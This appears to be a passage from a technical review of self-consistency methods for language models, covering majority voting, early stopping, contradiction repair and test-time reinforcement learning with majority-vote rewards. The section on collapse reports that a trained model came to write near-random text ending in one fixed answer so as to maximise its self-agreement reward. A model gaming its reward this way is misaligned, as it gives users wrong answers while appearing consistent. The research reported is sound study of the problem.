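They then sampled answers until one had received about 12 votes. On GSM8K, Mixtral's winning answer was right 38.0% of the time when they counted all responses, and 49.7% when they counted only those longer than 60 tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised this to 57.1%. On SST2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, all three methods scored between 90% and 91.1%.

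### Confidently wrong answers

Agreement was a weaker guide on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The students asked each question 50 times, using their own prompts. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, and from the AIME mathematics competition.

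Higher agreement among samples was associated with higher accuracy for every model and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement on GPQA and one of the weakest correlations. For 77% of its results, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

This error rate does not carry over to current reasoning models, because GPT-4.1, which Ding calls a frontier model, is an ordinary model from 2025. Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong. But Sonnet's overall lead over Opus was about two questions, so the test is too small to rank the models.

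*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, but that the level of agreement does not equal the probability that an answer is correct.

Ding compared GPT-4.1-mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting. On GPQA, average agreement across runs was 80% without written steps and 79% with them. The share of winning answers that were right rose from 52% to 58%, though the uncertainty range for that gain just includes zero. Among results with at least 80% agreement, the error rate fell from 39% to 28%. In this test, written steps left consistency about the same but appear to have made it a better sign of accuracy.

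Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions had little to do with the content of the answers. Ding changed the order of the options on 48 GPQA questions. The winning answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D less often than the other options, regardless of its content. Therefore, even if a model gives the same answer in all 50 samples, a different answer may win when the options are reordered.

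Agreement between different models doesn't prove an answer correct either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same 14 shared questions wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option. Their general preferences among the options alone would lead to about five such matches. Shared misconceptions could explain the extra matches, but so could errors in the answer key, which Ding suspects for a minority of the questions.

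### Returns on easy and hard tests

Voting improves accuracy little when one chain is nearly always right. Loo (2025) tested it on two Gemini 2.5 models in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, voting over 20 samples raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over one chain. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% with one chain to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which took about 15 times as much computation as one chain.

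Loo concludes that voting is now wasteful as a default and should be reserved for problems that a model cannot reliably solve in one attempt. The cost argument is sound for these two tests, but they were easy and the samples were small. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, and its gain on HotpotQA was a single question. With voting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate fell by four fifths, from 2% to 0.4%, which could be worth the money where mistakes are expensive.

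Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, and suggests that extra samples add noise to problems the model already solves. Under simple vote counting, extra samples cannot have this effect, because if the right answer is the model's most likely answer, a larger vote is more likely to return it, apart from small effects of ties. The decline must have come from questions where the most likely answer was wrong, from chance, or from the way Loo combined the answers. Loo used a second model to read the chains and pick the most consistent answer, and that model can also make mistakes.

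Voting still brings large gains on harder tests. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues measured these gains on open reasoning models in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). Each cell below gives average accuracy with one chain, then the accuracy at which adding more votes stopped helping.

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron3-30B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8 → 50.0% | 29.5 → 49.3% | 9.1 → 14.2% |
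| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 58.9 → 76.0% | 70.8 → 81.0% | 27.0 → 46.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78.9 → 90.0% | 90.2 → 96.7% | 34.5 → 57.6% |
| Brumo 2025 (mathematics) | 71.3 → 83.3% | 81.6 → 93.2% | 42.1 → 69.8% |

Voting therefore still helps models trained to reason at length. The smallest gains were 5.1 points for Ministral3-14B on the science test, where the most common answer was seldom right, and 6.5 points for Nemotron3-30B on AIME, where there was little room to improve. Many of the right answers in the table were to problems that the models often got wrong in a single attempt.

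### Costs and early stopping

Most of the benefit comes from the first few votes. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, Iwase and colleagues found that 45,000 generated tokens were enough for three quarters of the total gain. Reaching 99% of it took 2.5 million tokens, about 55 times as many.

One way to save tokens is to stop sampling once the vote is decided. In a vote of five, any remaining votes cannot change the result after three chains have agreed. With two possible answers, stopping at that point takes 4.1 votes on average if p is 0.6 and 3.2 if p is 0.95.

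Other rules stop before the result is certain. Loo cites Adaptive-Consistency, a method by Aggarwal and colleagues that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples while lowering accuracy by less than 0.1%. When Ding simulated stopping at a consensus, the average number of samples fell from 50 to 19.8 with no change in the error rate. Agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, but it worked well for deciding when to stop because a stopping rule only has to predict which answer would win the full vote.

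Using low agreement to send questions to a more expensive model worked less well. In Ding's simulation on GPQA, a system that sent uncertain questions to GPT-4.1 reached at most 36% accuracy, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 40% when it answered every question itself. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini on these questions, despite its higher cost.

### Giving more weight to answers that reappear

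Iwase and colleagues developed a way to recover some right answers that would lose an ordinary vote. Their method, prefix consistency, tests how stable each chain is:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program cuts off the last quarter of the chain.
3. The model continues from the cut and reaches an answer again.
4. An answer that appears both times counts for more than one that appears once. In the version that usually worked best, it counts eight times as much.

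Voting relies on right answers reappearing more often than wrong ones. On the HMMT problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 87.8% of its right answers but only 48.1% of its wrong ones. Right answers reappeared more often for all five models on all four tests, although the difference was small in one case (45.0% against 37.5%).

With two possible answers, it is easy to see when this helps. Let p be the chance that a chain gives the right answer, r the chance that a right answer reappears, and w the chance that a wrong one does. Chains whose two answers differ add the same weight to both sides, so only the repeated answers decide a large vote. The right answer wins if

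p × r > (1 − p) × w, or p > w / (r + w).

With the HMMT rates, the threshold is about 35%, compared with 50% for an ordinary vote. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, taking enough votes would then almost always give the right answer, whereas an ordinary vote would almost always give the wrong one. This is only an illustration, because the HMMT problems have many possible answers and the rates vary between problems.

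Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the method reached 99% of ordinary voting's gain with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. That count includes the tokens for rewriting the ends of the chains. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, it needed 5% of the tokens of ordinary voting, compared with 29% for a version of Adaptive-Consistency. But early stopping needed far fewer tokens for Nemotron3-30B on AIME and HMMT, where a single chain already did almost as well as voting could. Iwase and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but have not tested this.

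### Voting on answers that never match exactly

Ordinary voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters. It works poorly on code, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) proposed a method that does not count matching answers.

They start from m(a), the total probability that the model reaches answer a by any chain of thought. They then raise it to a power K and rescale it, so that the new probability of answer a is

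m(a)ᴷ / Σ m(b)ᴷ,

where the sum covers every possible answer b. This is the same as sampling K chains, starting again unless all of them agree, and returning the shared answer. If a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, K = 5 changes these to 0.88 and 0.12. As K grows, the method always returns the modal answer, just as voting does, so it cannot rescue a question whose modal answer is wrong.

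Waiting for identical programs would take far too long, so Arzhantsev and colleagues use an approximation. The model writes 32 chains of thought and then a single new answer, one token at a time. For each candidate token, the method multiplies the probabilities the model assigns it after each of the 32 chains. A token that is very unlikely after several chains therefore has little chance of appearing in the answer.

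The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns both use 32 chains.

| Test | One sampled answer | Majority vote | Marginal sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.5% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.6% | 30.9% | 34.3% |

Marginal sharpening was better on code, and voting was slightly better on mathematics, where a program can recognise equivalent answers. The gap on MATH-500 was only four problems out of 500, and the advantages on code also came from a few problems. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern.

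### Voting and faithful reasoning

Voting changes which answer a user sees but not how the model writes each chain. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether voting also affects how faithful the reasoning is. He gave four models 100 GSM8K problems and sampled 1, 5 and 20 chains for each. He also asked for a direct answer with no explanation, and counted a chain as faithful if its answer differed from the direct one.

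| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains. But each chain comes from a separate request, so Claude has no information about how many others the experimenter will draw. The average score of a chain should therefore be about the same whether there is one or 20. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 and back to 0.66 is far too large to be chance and points to a fault in the measurement.

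The accuracy figures also suggest a fault. A score of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 problems, so some of Claude's results are probably missing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with one chain, which is lower than the 84% that Faghih and colleagues measured for the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B on the same kind of problem. Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens and, when no other pattern matched, took the last number in the response as the answer. Either choice could have caused correct solutions to be marked wrong.

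The definition of faithfulness is also a problem, because a model may have used its steps even if they did not change its answer. A more informative test would compare the chains that reached the winning answer with those that reached other answers, since a vote separates only these two groups.

One of Mehta's examples illustrates the risk of voting. A babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A single chain gave the right answer, $10. Five chains gave $10, $12, $12, $12 and $10, so the vote returned $12.

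## Methods that force related answers to agree

Some methods directly aim to make a model's answers to related questions agree, whereas chain-of-thought prompting reduces contradictions only as a side effect, and voting never compares answers to different questions. Counterfactual-consistency prompting asks the model to reconcile its own answers, and it improved both consistency and accuracy on the before-and-after test. Alternatively, a separate program can revise the answers afterwards so that they agree, or a developer can reward agreement during training.

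### Repairing a contradiction between three answers

Suppose a model says that event A came before B, B came before C, and C came before A. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three cannot. Changing any one of them removes the contradiction:

| Answer changed | Resulting order | Wrong answers if the true order is A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | 1 |
| A before B | B, C, A | 2 |
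| B before C | C, A, B | 2 |
| C before A | A, B, C | 0 |

There is no logical reason to prefer one repair, because each changes a single answer. A program that picked one at random would make the answers consistent, but it would raise the number of wrong answers from 1 to 1.33 on average, lowering expected accuracy from 67% to 56%.

The model's confidence can break the tie. Suppose it gives the three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. If the program treats them as independent, the order A, B, C scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The other two repairs score 0.108 and 0.048, and the three orders that require changing two answers score 0.116 in total. The program therefore picks A, B, C, which has 51% of the total score. But if the model is most confident in its one wrong answer, the same rule changes a right answer and leaves two wrong ones.

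Asking more questions can also help. If the model also answers that A came before D and D came before C, changing "C before A" resolves every contradiction, while any other repair requires at least two changes. Choosing the repair with the fewest changes assumes that the model's mistakes are largely independent. If the model has the wrong date for A, all its answers about A may be wrong in the same direction without contradicting each other.

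### Programs that choose the best-fitting answers

Jung and colleagues developed an early method of this kind in *Maieutic Prompting* (2022). The model writes explanations for different possible answers, then explains those explanations, which produces a tree of statements. A program called a weighted MAX-SAT solver labels each statement true or false so that the labels satisfy the relations between statements as well as possible, and these labels determine the answer to the original question. The method was more accurate than all the few-shot prompts they compared it with, including chain-of-thought prompting, on three tests of common sense and fact-checking. Shi, Guo and colleagues use paraphrases for a similar purpose in *Finding the Cracks* (2026), choosing the answer that matches most often across the original question and its rewordings.

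Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested whether models' answers agree across whole sets of events and places. They had 12 models compare every pair in a set, such as 20 historical figures, and drew an arrow from the item the model judged earlier to the one it judged later. A loop of arrows, such as from A to B to C and back to A, is a contradiction. Their inconsistency score is the share of pairs whose arrows point backwards in the best order their program finds.

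| Model | Works of art | Ancient figures | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% |

The score can reach 100% because the models compare each pair in both directions, so a model that always answered "before" would contradict itself on every pair. o4-mini was trained to reason but contradicted itself more than GPT-4o on all three sets.

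Lin, Tao and colleagues tried two repairs. The graph-based one finds groups of items caught in loops, puts the items in order using the number of arrows pointing to each, and reverses the arrows that go against that order. The energy-based one gives each item a position x on a line. For every claim that i comes before j, it adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is zero only if j is at least one unit further along than i. The program then moves the items to reduce the total penalty.

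Neither method can resolve the three-event example by itself, so the result would depend on an arbitrary starting point. The graph method ties because each event has one arrow pointing to it. The energy method also ties because, with the events one unit apart, the three one-change repairs each have a total penalty of 3.

The repairs work better when there are more items and few mistakes. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the arrows in the true order of the US states, the energy method nearly recovered that order if few were reversed. Its error rate grew almost in proportion to the share reversed, up to about 30%.

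Some real mistakes are systematic. Many of the models had trouble comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A model that always reversed them would produce a consistent map of the United States with east and west swapped, leaving no contradictory loops to repair. Lin, Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit by treating consistency and agreement with reality as separate aims, and they point out that a model could coherently describe a world in which every country is at the North Pole.

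The energy method also doesn't always find the best order. For DeepSeek-V2-16B's answers about recent figures, its order contradicted 213 of at most 380 arrows. The reverse order would have contradicted at most 167.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model samples 64 responses to each question, and a program takes the most common answer, â, as if it were correct. The reward for a response y is

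r(y) = 1 if y ends in â, and 0 otherwise.

Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the process repeats. DeepSeek's accuracy reward for R1-Zero had the same form but used the correct answer instead of the majority answer. The majority reward directly trains run-to-run consistency, but it does not compare a "before" answer with an "after" answer.

In the babysitter problem, the three chains that ended in $12 would earn the reward and the two correct ones would not. Voting would return the wrong answer once, but training on this reward would make the model more likely to give it in future.

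Even so, the early results were impressive. The table shows average accuracy before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC (mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8% | 28.6 → 48.9% | 32.7 → 73.0% | 24.9 → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

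Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Since it did worse on easier problems while writing long responses, it probably had trouble with more than the mathematics. After training on the easiest problems, its responses to them averaged 624 tokens and its accuracy on them was 71.2%.

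Training also raised accuracy above what voting achieved at the start. On AMC, the 1.5B model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the original model's accuracy with a majority vote over 16 answers. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels changing during training, since a better model produces more accurate majority answers to learn from.

They also explain how training can work when the majority answer is often wrong. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the 7B model's majority answers were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The most common answer made up 16.6% of responses on average, so most wrong responses differed from it and correctly received no reward.

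This reward accuracy makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose that out of 100 responses, 15 share a wrong answer, 5 are right and 80 give other, differing wrong answers. Then 80% of the rewards are correct, because those 80 responses rightly earn nothing, but all 15 responses that earn a reward are wrong. *TRUER* (2026) found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors late in training, when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned from its own majority answers on MATH-500.

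### From agreement to collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, and tested it on problems outside those sets. At its best, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. With two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with the correct answers.

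On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply. With 16 problems per step, the peak came before the model had seen the whole set once. The majority reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Training with the correct answers continued to improve accuracy.

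That strategy maximizes this reward, just as a constant answer gave Elazar and colleagues' baseline a perfect consistency score. Here, though, training pushed the model towards the strategy.

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy did not collapse. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, so all its responses earned the same reward and it had little left to learn. They suggest that a large training set keeps supplying new problems, which encourages the model to find a single answer it can give to all of them.

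He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the reward does to a single question. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, a complete update changes it to

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a probability of 60% becomes 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training goes only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues proved that the probability still approaches 100% if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is right.

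In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence all helped at first and later failed. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training mostly made the model more certain of its existing answer.

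This seems to conflict with one result, in which training on problems that the model usually got wrong made it answer two unseen problems correctly. But He and colleagues had picked the same two problems that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so more certainty was likely to help.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems and found more losses than gains. Overall, accuracy dropped on 21.6% of problems, while the model newly learned to solve only 0.7%. The damage varied widely on MATH-500:

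| Model | Problems that got worse | Problems newly learned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 43.9 → 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% | 77.2 → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 52.9 → 89.1% |

Average accuracy rose for all three models, so the averages did not show the losses. But Llama's average would probably not have risen 8 points if the model had lost much accuracy on more than half of the problems, so many of its losses may have been small.

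These results also complicate He and colleagues' theorem, because they suggest that training can do worse than lock in the original majority answer. For the Llama problems that ended up worse or always wrong, the right answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but by the last third of training it almost never did. The majority must have changed from right to wrong on many of these problems, perhaps because training on other problems affected the model's answers.

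### Ways to delay the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaked. Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, and they could pick these problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers agreed most. They also tried collecting the majority answers once from the original model and using them as fixed labels. Training was then stable and about as effective, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, though it would still learn any mistakes in them.

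Lin, Kuai and colleagues track how often a problem's majority answer changes and give a small reward to common minority answers while the majority is still changing. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.5% accuracy across four tests, compared with 42.3% under ordinary majority training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) stabilises training by taking the reward from another view of the data rather than directly from the model being trained.

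Rewarding rare answers can also keep a model from settling on one answer too soon. Hwang and Hwang (2026) proved in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that methods that treat all answers alike can keep the right answer among a model's samples but cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one. On MATH-500, their bonus for rare answers raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts, but lowered average accuracy on a single attempt.

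Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* why no fix of this kind is complete. Taking more samples only makes the label match the modal answer more reliably. Detecting a wrong modal answer generally requires outside information, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### When a model approves its own work

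Many systems have a model check what it has written. This works only if the model applies the same standards when it writes and when it checks. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models do this, using ten models and 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became correct, then answered the new question. In others, it wrote an example of a concept or a deliberately flawed argument, and later judged its own work.

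On a scale where 0 meant chance agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement, models usually recognised a valid example they had given (0.89 on average) but were less reliable when they had listed several (0.60).

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after accounting for accuracy on a medical exam. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so a rise of 0.1 in the consistency score went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The p-value was 0.036 after allowing for correlation between results within each model and each concept.

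This result is surprising, but it rests on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell to 0.147, p = 0.66). The link was also much weaker without the test of whether a model approves a right answer with incomplete reasoning.

Leniency could explain part of the pattern. A model that approves almost anything will often give consistent answers, and it may also accept medical advice that leaves out a warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to say "yes". Their study gives a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone, though it doesn't show that making a model more consistent causes mistakes.

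### Checks that bring in outside information

Comparing related answers can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses, such as a habit of answering "yes" both when asked whether one event came before another and when asked whether it came after. But no comparison of a model's own answers can expose errors that are consistent with each other. If two texts describe the same events in opposite orders and a model gives identical answers about both, a program that has only those answers will infer the same order for both texts and be wrong about one of them.

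A check can avoid this problem if its result depends on something other than the model's judgment. Suppose a model gives x sin x as the integral of x cos x in 50 out of 50 attempts. A vote would be unanimous, but differentiating the answer shows that it is wrong. The derivative of x sin x is sin x + x cos x, which is about 1.38 at x = 1, whereas x cos x is about 0.54.

He and colleagues describe similar checks for other tasks. A computer can run a program against test cases, or use the proof-checking language Lean to verify each step of a proof. Checking a solution often takes little computation, even though finding it may be very hard. Unlike a majority vote, these checks don't become less reliable as the model changes. He and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training with such checks avoids the collapse they saw with majority rewards.

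Outside checks can be combined with voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes in each round of majority training. It uses a tool to check the answers before the model learns from them, and the result of the check can change which answer earns the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also argues for keeping some evidence independent of the training process, because a rising internal reward can hide failures.

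These checks can miss errors outside what they test. A program can pass every test case and still fail on another input. Lean can confirm a proof of a formal statement, but the model may have translated the original question into the wrong statement. Calculating 12 × 50 in code would confirm the arithmetic in the babysitter problem but would not reveal that the model forgot to convert minutes to hours. A useful check for before-and-after questions would need an independent record of when the events happened, such as a dated timeline.
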